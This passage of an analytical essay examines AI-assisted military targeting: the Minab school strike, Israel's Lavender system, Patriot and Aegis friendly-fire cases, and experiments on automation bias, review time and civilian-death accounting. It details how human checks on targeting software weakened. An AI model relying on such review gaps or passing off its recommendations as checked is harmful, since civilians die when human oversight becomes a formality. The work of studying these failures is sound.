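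If so, the software weakened the review without having made the original error. An officer who believes that a program has already checked for stale data has less reason to check for it himself, even though the program may never have been designed to do so.

### How far the software was at fault

Reports of the cause changed between March and September. On 11 March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered AI models and other software. The officials said new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they thought was an ordinary human one. A week later Albergotti reported much the same from former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. He also argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because a closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search would have revealed the school.

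In July, CNN cited three sources who said that the Pentagon's software for developing targets contained warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency". The sources said this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). One of them said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened: "It was obviously old info."

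In September, Bloomberg cited people involved in the Pentagon's internal review, who listed over-reliance on AI alongside outdated intelligence and staff cuts. The headline of Erfan's summary, that the Pentagon "blames AI", therefore overstates the finding. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

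The March and September reports are compatible. Officials in March described how a school came to have a military label, which people had caused long before Maven recommended targets in Iran. Bloomberg's sources also described why nobody removed the label in the last days before the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. This is also consistent with over-reliance, since a person can approve a recommendation without examining it.

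The July report is harder to reconcile with the September one. CNN's sources said that software warned of old data and commanders went ahead anyway, while Bloomberg's said that staff were waiting for a warning from Maven that never came. The warnings may have covered the age of many files at once without singling out Minab, or they may have appeared in a different program from the one the staff were relying on. A better alert might have saved the school if the staff saw no warning, but better software would have made no difference if commanders saw a clear one and overrode it. The sources are anonymous, and some may have had reasons to direct attention away from their own offices.

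After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags "inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". The addition doesn't prove that the company was negligent, because a supplier builds what its customer orders. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and therefore don't get them. If Lewis is right, the missing alert was a failure of procurement as well as engineering, which makes it an institutional failure like the staff cuts and the unlinked databases.

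O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had yet to release its own findings. Investigators gave them to Central Command in April, and a US official told CNN that the delay since then reflected failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections, which took place on 3 November. Until the report is published, most of what is known about the causes comes from anonymous descriptions of the investigation.

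The military was also slow to learn from the strike. Analysts finished the first two stages of a standard damage assessment within a week, but by early July nobody had ordered the third, in which the DIA would normally review all the imagery and other intelligence. Sources told CNN that Central Command had restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders still striking Iran could have used the interviews to avoid similar mistakes. The official replied that the independent investigation had replaced the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of the sources disagreed. In 2021, after an American strike killed ten civilians in Kabul, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

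### Missing checks and missing sources in Gaza

Minab was a single strike on a building, whereas in Gaza review weakened over a long campaign against people. The Israeli army reduced the number of human sources required to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one, and some units used none.

The differences between units are some of the best evidence that practice matters separately from software and orders. If the military is right that its policy was the same for all units, then of two men whose phone records produced the same score, one could have been struck and the other spared because different units handled their files. But the units may also have faced different fighting and different pressure from their commanders, and no public data link each unit's practices to the results of its strikes.

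A rule that requires two sources could also fail because reports to senior commanders did not separate algorithmic findings from human ones. Suppose a commander thinks a candidate is as likely to be wrong as right, and then receives two reports in its favour. Each report is nine times as likely to appear if the candidate is right as if it is wrong. If the reports are independent, the odds that the candidate is right become 81 to 1, and the commander can be about 99% sure. If the second report merely repeats the algorithm's finding in an analyst's words, it adds no evidence, so the odds are only 9 to 1 and the commander can be 90% sure.

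A commander who cannot tell these cases apart will expect about one mistake in 80 strikes but may make one in 10. On paper, he will also have followed the two-source rule. An auditor would have trouble finding the problem later, because the reports do not show which strikes depended on the algorithm.

The origin of information was also unclear in the Iran campaign. Two people familiar with the planning told The Washington Post that many locations on the target lists came from Israeli intelligence. It is unclear whether any of that intelligence concerned the school. The Israeli military said it had found no connection between its forces and what happened there.

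### Patriot and Aegis

Air-defence crews had to decide how far to trust automated systems long before Maven. The US Army's Patriot fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles from the ground, and the Navy's Aegis does so from ships. Unlike decision-support systems, both can fire on their own if their operators allow it. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, compares how the two services used them.

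Aegis crews write and test sets of instructions, called doctrine statements, that specify which kinds of track the system may engage and how much it may do on its own. The ship's captain decides which statements to activate. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews ran their system in a largely automatic mode, and their training had taught them to trust it.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery received no identification signal from the jet, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. On 2 April another Patriot unit killed an American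 Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system wrongly reported a ballistic missile.

The large number of friendly flights made such deaths more likely. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties within reach of up to 60 Patriot units. The units had millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could be expected to happen at some point. The main protection against such an error would have been a crew that questioned the system's alarms.

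In the best-known Aegis error, crew members misreported data that the system had recorded correctly. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis recorded that the airliner was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might. O'Connor recalls that later investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel.

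The Patriot crews accepted a false classification from their system, while the *Vincennes* crew acted on a belief that their system's data contradicted. Keeping people firmly in charge, as the Navy did, seems to have changed the kind of mistakes they made rather than prevented them. Three incidents across 15 years cannot prove that doctrine caused the difference, and the circumstances also differed. Patriot crews expected ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to question a classification. The *Vincennes* was in a gunfight with Iranian boats, and its large screens did not show altitude, a design flaw.

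Bloomberg's account of Minab resembles the Patriot cases because the staff reportedly trusted a recommendation they should have tested. But the Central Command staff had far longer than a minute to test it.

### Does practice only reflect orders?

Someone who thinks that orders drive the results can object that leaders decide budgets, staffing and pace, and that poor practice lower down is simply a result of those decisions. Much of the Minab evidence supports this. Hegseth made lethality the priority, and the civilian-protection staff shrank under him. According to CNN's sources, senior commanders, not tired analysts, bypassed the warnings. A former Pentagon official told AP that the bombing followed naturally from the staff cuts and Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

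Admiral Frank Bradley's career also fits the objection. As head of the Joint Special Operations Command, he welcomed his three civilian-harm advisers, ordered studies of past strikes that had gone wrong and changed procedures in response. Bryant told ProPublica that he and his colleagues had viewed Bradley "as a model". Under Hegseth, Bradley defended a second strike that killed survivors of the first strike on a boat in the Caribbean. His reforms show that one commander can improve practice, though his later conduct suggests that such improvements may not last when senior leadership changes.

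However, several of the failures at Minab predate Hegseth's orders. The target database dates from the 1980s, and the analyst's note failed to reach it six years before he took office. Auditors had criticised the system under an earlier administration. No leader is known to have ordered anyone to keep the note out. The cuts removed people who might have compensated for these defects, but did not create the defects.

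A much older strike had similar causes, although it happened under a different president, in a different war and without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had used outdated maps and wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because "our work force has been spread thin". The New York Times recalled his remark in its report on Minab.

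An official can abolish a team in weeks, but recruiting and training one takes years. The civilian-harm programme began with an action plan in 2022, opened its main centre in 2023, and was still adding staff in 2024. As war with Iran approached, Central Command could refill only some of the posts it had lost. An order in February 2026 to recheck every old target would have faced the same staff shortage, and The New Arab reports that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began.

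Suppose the plan called for striking 1,000 targets on the first day, but the staff could properly recheck only 300 (an invented figure) beforehand. At least 700 strikes would then rely on old files. The commander could order the opening day cut to 300 targets, but that limit would come from years of decisions about databases, careers and budgets, most of them made by people who were not planning this war. A commander could exceed the limit unknowingly or, as CNN's sources describe, knowingly for the sake of speed.

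Counting all those earlier decisions as orders would save the objection only by making it impossible to disprove, since somebody in authority approved every budget and every delay. The objection would also no longer be about rules of engagement. Linking the analyst's tool to the target database might have been enough to take the school off the list, without any change to those rules.

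## Whether people can catch the system's errors in the time they have

The views first differ on how well people can review the system's output. If analysts can find most of the wrong names and buildings on a list, a low confidence threshold mainly takes up their time. If they cannot, most of the system's errors reach the officer who approves strikes, and the threshold, or the order behind it, matters a great deal. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. Reviewers may have too little time, or they may have enough and still defer to the system.

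### Twenty seconds or five hours

The shortest reported reviews of Lavender's candidates took about 20 seconds and confirmed only that the target was male, according to the investigation excerpted in Longreads' *Lavender the AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024). The Washington Post reports review times of three minutes to five hours. B., an officer quoted by Common Dreams, said he did dozens of the short checks a day. He also said that "at first, we did checks", which implies that reviews became less thorough as the war went on.

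The table shows how much work each figure implies for 100 candidates, and for the 37,000 people Lavender had reportedly marked at its peak.

| Time per candidate | 100 candidates | 37,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 33 minutes | 206 hours |
| 3 minutes | 5 hours | 1,850 hours |
| 5 hours | 500 hours | 185,000 hours |

About 300 soldiers staffed the Israeli targets centre around the clock early in the war, according to the Post. If that was the whole staff and each soldier worked eight hours a day, the centre had 2,400 hours of labour a day. Reviewing all 37,000 names would have taken less than a day at three minutes per name, about 15 days at an hour per name, and 77 days at five hours. The real times would have been longer, because the same soldiers also handled Gospel's targets. Even so, a shortage of staff hours doesn't seem enough to explain a 20-second check. B.'s account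 also suggests this, since 60 checks of 20 seconds take only 20 minutes.

The officers gave another reason. They spent only seconds on each person because the list was so long and most people on it mattered so little, according to the summary of their account in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* (Meyer, 2024). Elliott thinks Lavender could have been a useful starting point, like a specialised search engine, if the army had employed enough analysts to investigate every name.

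Checking the target's sex catches very few mistakes. It can reveal that a woman is using a phone the system attributes to a man, but it cannot distinguish a fighter from a male clerk or a fighter's brother. In the invented army's longer list, with 16,000 fighters and 7,200 other people, suppose one in ten of the others is a woman. Removing all the women from the list raises precision from 69% to 71%.

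More elaborate checks can have the same weakness. The Post describes soldiers who obtained live photographs of people in their homes and used facial-recognition software to compare them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches appeared accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed the people were still active members. A match could establish a person's identity, but not whether he should have been in the database.

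Reviewers also need the skill to interpret what they find. Before the war, Unit 8200's leaders had cut Arabic-language specialists while hiring engineers. By October 2023, engineers and other technical staff made up 60% of the unit, twice their share a decade earlier. Even five hours with a recorded phone call helps an analyst little if he cannot follow the slang.

### What review adds to a list

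Review improves a list only if reviewers remove a larger share of the wrong candidates than of the right ones. The table shows how several kinds of review would change the invented army's longer list.

| What the reviewers remove | Fighters left | Others left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 16,000 | 7,200 | 69% |
| Half of the fighters and half of the others | 8,000 | 3,600 | 69% |
| 5% of the fighters and half of the others | 15,200 | 3,600 | 81% |
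| 5% of the fighters and 87% of the others | 15,200 | 936 | 94% |

The second row describes reviewers who reject files at random. They spare 3,600 people who are not fighters, but the people still on the list are no more likely to be fighters than before. Reviewers who are generally suspicious of the machine get the same result if they cannot tell when its advice is wrong.

Before review, the list has 16,000 fighters and 7,200 others, so the odds that a listed person is a fighter are about 2.2 to 1. Review multiplies those odds by the share of fighters the reviewers keep, divided by the share of others they keep. In the third row, that ratio is 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9. This raises the odds to about 4.2 to 1, a precision of 81%.

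Whether review can make up for a loose threshold depends on the same two shares. The army's stricter threshold produced a list of 10,000 fighters and 960 others before review. If reviewers remove half of the wrong names from the loose threshold's longer list, 3,600 remain, almost four times as many. They would have to remove about 87% to bring the number down to 960. If they can do that, the loose threshold is the better choice, because the army gets slightly fewer wrong names and 5,200 more fighters. The dispute between the views therefore depends partly on the share of a system's errors that a person catches, which researchers can measure.

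### The West Point experiment

Reviewers can be prone to automation bias, accepting a machine's advice when other evidence shows it is wrong, or to algorithm aversion, rejecting advice that is right. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, for both. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had been to university.

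The public sample came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024), which reported the survey, found that automation bias varied with people's experience of AI in a pattern resembling the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten test rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and some of the features partly or wholly hidden. In each round they gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. They were told that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that this adviser was either extensively tested or still being tested. The advice was right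 or wrong at random.

The researchers measured the two errors using only AI advice from the five easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the aircraft against the guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

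The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are low partly because of the denominators the researchers used. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and about 44% of all rounds came with AI advice, so the cadets had advice in roughly 519 easier rounds. Their denominator of 516 must therefore include rounds in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. If half the advice was wrong, the cadets made 20 errors in about 258 rounds with wrong advice, or 8%, and the public made 143 in about 796, or 18%.

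Those rates are close to the adjusted ones, which come from a statistical model of 870 rounds with wrong advice. The model controls for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public. They do not overlap, so the gap between the groups is fairly reliable. The better estimate of how often a cadet accepted a mistake is 8.3%.

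The figures for algorithm aversion are much less informative. If the advice was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, the 229 counted as aversion are the 89% in which they didn't switch to it. Cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most of those rounds they had probably already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. Their conclusion that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups is therefore unreliable.

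**The effect of a label.** Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the survey called the adviser extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it said testing was still under way. It made almost no difference to them whether the adviser was an AI or a human. The public responded to neither distinction. (A summary table in the paper gives overall switching rates about twice as high as its text does, so the comparison is safer than the percentages themselves.)

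Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, because a tested system normally deserves more confidence. In the experiment, though, chance determined whether the advice was right under both labels, so the label did not indicate accuracy. The cadets were responding to a claim they could not check, and the 90% accuracy figure for Lavender was a similar claim. If officers respond to such figures as the cadets did, a misleading one could make them less likely to question a wrong name.

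The paper credits military education for the cadets' performance, but its own model gives little support to the AI part of that explanation. Participants who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the public, but practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice either. The experiment cannot identify what made the cadets harder to mislead.

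The study also leaves out several features of real targeting. Participants always received advice before they could revise an answer, so the researchers could not observe errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system gave no alert. Staff reportedly made this kind of error before the Minab strike. Nobody died if a cadet was wrong, and the reward for taking part was a bonus worth 0.1% of the course's points. The survey described the adviser's testing in words and showed no numerical score. In the rounds that counted, participants had enough visual evidence to find the right answer, unlike an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name without opening the intelligence behind it.

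### When reviewers cannot check the advice

People defer much more to a system's advice when they can no longer see the evidence. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulated drone-strike experiments, with 135 and 423 participants. In each round, participants saw eight pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

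When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from 65% to 41% in the second. Although the robot had introduced itself as fallible, participants in the second experiment rated its ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Nobody told them afterwards who had been right, so nothing in the simulation could correct their impression.

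These percentages are not directly comparable with the West Point ones, because Holbrook and colleagues counted reversals only among disagreements, and some of those reversals corrected a mistake. But the size of the effect, and the fact that less confident participants reversed their judgments more often, fit the idea that people rely on a machine when they cannot check for themselves. Participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian", which the researchers interpret as reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

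The participants were students and members of the public, and the researchers say that their memory task does not resemble real military procedures. But in both the task and the shortest reviews in Gaza, the person approving the strike has a machine's assessment and no independent evidence about the target.

### Time pressure and fatigue

The evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people more likely to follow a system's wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Each time, the experts worked against the clock on half the images. The AI improved their results overall, but in about 7% of cases its wrong advice overturned a judgement that an expert had got right alone. Time pressure did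 not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the errors larger, because hurried experts gave the AI's estimate more weight.

This matters for collateral damage estimates, which are numbers too. Researchers measure the influence of advice by how far a person moves towards it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. Suppose an analyst thinks 12 civilians are in a building, the software estimates 4, and the analyst gives the advice a weight of 0.5, for a final estimate of 8. If the officer on duty may accept up to 10 civilian deaths, the strike no longer needs a general's approval, although nobody has learned anything new about the building. The analyst has not blindly accepted the software's figure and may see 8 as a careful compromise.

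*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found something similar when participants compared photographs of faces. They followed a facial-recognition system most, and gained the most from its help, when they had the least time. They did not accept significantly more of its errors under time pressure, but the simulated system made so few errors that the study could easily have missed an increase. At every speed, participants using the system were less accurate than the system alone would have been.

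That last result is evidence against the assumption that adding a person always makes a decision more accurate. But overall accuracy counts missing a fighter and bombing the wrong person as equal mistakes, and an army may not want to. If a list has 990 fighters and 10 other people, reviewers who remove 5% of the fighters and half of the others wrongly reject about 50 fighters to spare five people. Overall accuracy falls, but the reviewers may still have done the right thing, depending on how much worse it is to bomb the wrong person than to miss a fighter.

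Studies disagree about whether more time makes people less likely to defer to AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which participants who had longer to decide were more likely to drop their first decision and accept the AI's recommendation. Rosbach and colleagues also cite earlier studies with results in both directions. More time helps reviewers who use it to look for evidence, but those with nothing else to examine may use it to persuade themselves that the system is right.

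In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, participants searched for undersea threats, sometimes with software that marked possible targets. The software did not improve their performance when they were alert. When they were tired, they detected threats about as well with the software as before, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A tired analyst's stated confidence may therefore be less useful to a commander, which is a concern for a centre that operates around the clock.

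Real stakes might make people more careful than they are in a laboratory. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants made diagnoses with and without AI support. Those who faced higher stakes took longer over the AI-supported diagnoses than those who faced lower stakes, but both groups still decided faster with the AI than without it. In war, some of the stakes also discourage caution. An officer may fear killing a family, but he may also fear sparing a man who later kills soldiers, and his superiors may notice only the second mistake.

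### Why a more reliable system can make reviewers less watchful

A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently very accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. The likely reason is that checking seems less worthwhile when it rarely turns up an error. An analyst who checks 50 names a day will come across about 15 wrong ones if the list is 69% precise, but only one every two days if it is 99% precise. In the second case, a week of careful checking changes almost nothing, so skimming seems like a sensible use of his time.

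This can cancel much of the benefit of better software. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10 of every 100 candidates are wrong and reviewers catch half, so 5 get through. Engineers then halve the system's errors to 5 in 100, but the reviewers relax and catch only one in ten, so about 4.5 still get through. If the staff also cut the time for each review because the system has improved, more errors may get through than before.

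Feedback could restore some caution, because analysts who regularly learn that they approved a wrong name have a reason to keep checking. But +972 Magazine reported that the Israeli army stopped assessing its strikes on junior militants. After that, analysts who approved those names would have seen few of their mistakes, however many they made, and could reasonably have concluded that the system was working.

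### Remedies for reviewers

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they receive a recommendation, or showing it only if they ask. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overreliance. But the participants in their own study committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still reversed it when the robot disagreed. A first judgement seems to protect against overreliance only if people have good reason to be confident in it.

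Judging a target before seeing the AI's recommendation also takes time. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes an experiment in which people under time pressure decided faster if they saw the recommendation first than if they judged first, with similar accuracy. This is a serious argument against judging first when a target is about to move, but a weaker one when a name may stay on a list for weeks.

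With a system like Lavender, an analyst can hardly judge someone before the system does, because the analyst receives the file only after the system has flagged that person. An army could get closer to an independent judgement by hiding the score and mixing in files of people the system had not flagged. The analyst would then need a reason other than the file's arrival to call someone a fighter.

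**Showing the system's confidence.** In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, a low confidence score made clinicians trust the AI less, agree with it less and take longer. A high score slightly raised their trust. The paper also cites research in which pilots who saw continuously updated confidence levels were less likely to follow a system blindly.

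These results may not carry over to a target list, because the confidence threshold removes low-scoring candidates before reviewers see the list. Reviewers therefore rarely see the warning that made the clinicians slow down. The scores they do see can only reassure them, falsely if the scores are poorly calibrated. An army might do better to show reviewers how often past candidates with similar scores turned out to be wrong, if it has kept those records.

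**Explaining the advice.** Telling reviewers why the system flagged someone may not help them catch its errors, even though it should make a bad reason easier to spot. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied on an AI's predictions more when explanations came with them, but much of the increase came from predictions that were wrong, and people's accuracy hardly changed. The most persuasive explanations also slowed people down a great deal, so a longer review time does not prove that the reviewer was checking anything.

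An explanation written to convince does not give an analyst access to the evidence. "Changed phones three times and belongs to a group with a known militant" sounds incriminating, but the analyst can test it only by opening the phone records and asking who else fits that description. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which similarly concludes that the most effective designs push people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. The review also finds that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

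**Saving attention for the hard cases.** In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) treat human judgement as a finite resource. They want armies to train it because no set of rules can cover everything that matters in a decision to kill. They also warn that a person formally in charge may lack the understanding, speed or mental capacity to intervene.

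When review time is limited, it makes sense to spend more of it on doubtful cases. With five hours for 100 candidates, a team can give each one three minutes, or it can give 12 minutes to each of the 20 most doubtful and 45 seconds to each of the other 80. The second plan works well if the team knows which cases are doubtful. If it relies on the system's own scores to choose them, mistakes that the system scored with high confidence get only 45 seconds each, though they most need human review. Randomly choosing some of the cases for longer review would give the team a chance of finding those mistakes.

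None of these remedies has strong evidence behind it for military targeting, but an army could measure their effects on its own staff. It could put 50 files on people it knows to be civilians into a queue of 1,000 and count how many the reviewers reject. If they reject 25, they are catching about half of such errors. Adding files on known fighters would show how many correct candidates they discard. The planted files would also make errors common enough that reviewers have reason to look for them. The organisers would have to remove every planted file before approval, because missing one could kill someone. If the planted civilians are easy to recognise, the test will overstate how many errors the reviewers catch.

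Such a test would also help separate biased reviewers from reviewers who are following instructions. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from decisions higher up, not from an individual's automation bias. The officers in Gaza who said the army had asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order were describing such a procedure. They might have done well on the West Point test and still approved the same names.

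## What the record of civilian harm shows about each cause

Supporters of AI in targeting expect it to save civilians. They argue that commanders often lack good information about who is near a target, and that software can provide it sooner and leave people more time for judgement. Critics expect more strikes and more deaths. Casualty records can only partly test these claims, because armed forces rarely disclose which strikes involved AI.

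### The case that AI reduces harm

In 2025 Palantir engineers demonstrated software meant to reveal civilians near a target. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes one tool, the Collateral Concern Check, which searches for places such as schools, hospitals and housing within a user-set distance of the target. It always searches the no-strike list, and the user chooses the other data sources and the number of checks. An optional AI tool looks for signs of civilians in material that staff have no time to review, such as aid workers' reports, photographs and social-media posts. A targeting officer confirms or rejects each finding.

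This could correct a known weakness of collateral damage estimates, which may rely on old counts of residents. But the benefit depends on the check's settings, since a check that searched only an outdated no-strike list would not find sites missing from that list.

Supporters also expect AI to help analysts review more of the data that sensors collect. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalls in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* that his staff left "a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It bases this claim on software features, such as a step where people validate AI labels, and cites no test of the resulting decisions.

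Whether software gives analysts more time per target depends on how many targets they handle. Maven's founding director estimated that analysts once spent 3% of their time on analysis, or about 14 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If software frees another four hours for analysis, each target gets almost 18 times as much time as before, but that gain disappears if the number of targets also grows 18-fold.

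In Iran, American forces used at least some of the gain from AI to strike faster. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that people were losing the ability to cross-check the results. In a March statement for Central Command, quoted by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, Admiral Cooper promised speed and human control but made no claim about civilian deaths.

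David Deptula, a retired general who led air operations early in the Afghanistan war, supports such tools for another reason. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that policy had restricted the bombing more than any lack of intelligence had. Planners told him that in 2015 approval for a target in Syria could take more than 45 days, because some targets required certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Better detection of civilians could give commanders that assurance sooner. Deptula adds that people also die because of restraint. Restrictive rules once led American forces to pass up a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, and he asks how many people died as a result.

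If he is right, software that makes each strike safer also removes a reason not to strike. CSIS credits Maven with a tenfold increase in the number of targets that US forces can hit in a day. At ten times the pace, deaths per strike would have to fall by 90% to keep the daily toll the same. A faster campaign might also end sooner and save lives, which a count of strike victims would not show. The war in Gaza, however, was more intense than the earlier ones and much longer.

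Deptula does not expect to use these tools in a war with China, where there might be thousands of targets a day and commanders would sit in bunkers far from civilians. The first day in Iran, with more than 1,000 targets, was already close to that scale, but some targets were next to civilians.

Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a non-profit group, accepts that AI could help armies kill fewer civilians, but she sees a tension between acting fast and checking thoroughly who lives near a target. A pilot's story in the same article shows the benefit of waiting. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, flying an F-16 over Afghanistan, decided not to bomb a town from which fighters were shooting at an American convoy. The fire was doing little damage, and 15 minutes later a gunship arrived and destroyed the firing positions. Software that lists nearby aircraft could make such a choice easier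 if the pilot is willing to wait.

### How accurate Maven has been

The published accuracy figures for Maven are old, and they vary with the setting. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building a week after combat trials began in December 2017. According to Manson's book, however, the first models scored below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and sometimes below 10%. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, says that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had a 30% rate in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the software had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

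According to Pentagon figures published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while human analysts from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps were correct 84% of the time. CSIS says Maven has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no newer accuracy figure.

Even in 2024, the software's lower score did not mean that it would cause more wrongful deaths. Such a score can fall because of missed objects or wrong labels, and only a wrong label can lead to bombing the wrong place. In an invented example, software finds 60 of 100 tanks and mislabels five lorries as tanks, while analysts find 84 tanks and mislabel 20 lorries. The analysts find more tanks, but 19% of the objects they label as tanks are lorries, compared with 8% for the software. Software that finds 60% of the tanks also adds information if nobody would otherwise have watched the footage.

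Tests of newer models cover different tasks. In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), language models read synthetic social-media posts and sorted the simulated users who wrote them into targets, close associates and people of no interest. One model took about 11 minutes to process a typical sample that a person would need 2.5 hours to read. Anthropic treats the scores as a comparison between models, not a measure of accuracy in real settings. In another simulation, by the evaluation company Vals, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the Minab school as a military target in 69% to 72% of trials, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026). Vals did not assess real-world accuracy either.

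*Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international-law blog Opinio Juris, argues that evaluators should test the model together with its data, its operators, the chain of command and the pace of work. A model that does well on a fixed set of images may do much worse when staff have to process thousands of its outputs in a hurry.

An accurate detection can also lead to a wrongful strike. In a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. A test of object detection would count this as a success even if the three men inside were farm labourers, as the survivor says. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of his article, reports that most American surveillance was trained on al-Baghdadi's compound, about 300 metres away. He adds that the US military rejected the survivor's claim and never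 released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book, so for more than six years any outside count of AI-assisted strikes would have omitted it.

### An accounting of civilian deaths

A simple formula can compare the causes. Let *m* be the share of strikes aimed at someone who is not a fighter, and *k* the average number of bystanders killed per strike. If each strike is aimed at one person and kills him, then

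civilian deaths = strikes × (*m* + *k*).

A lower confidence threshold raises *m*, and also the number of strikes if the army attacks the extra candidates. A higher civilian-casualty limit raises *k* and adds strikes, because officers can approve attacks they would previously have had to refer to their superiors or drop. Better review lowers *m* by removing wrong names, and can lower *k* if staff correct an old count of who lives in a building.

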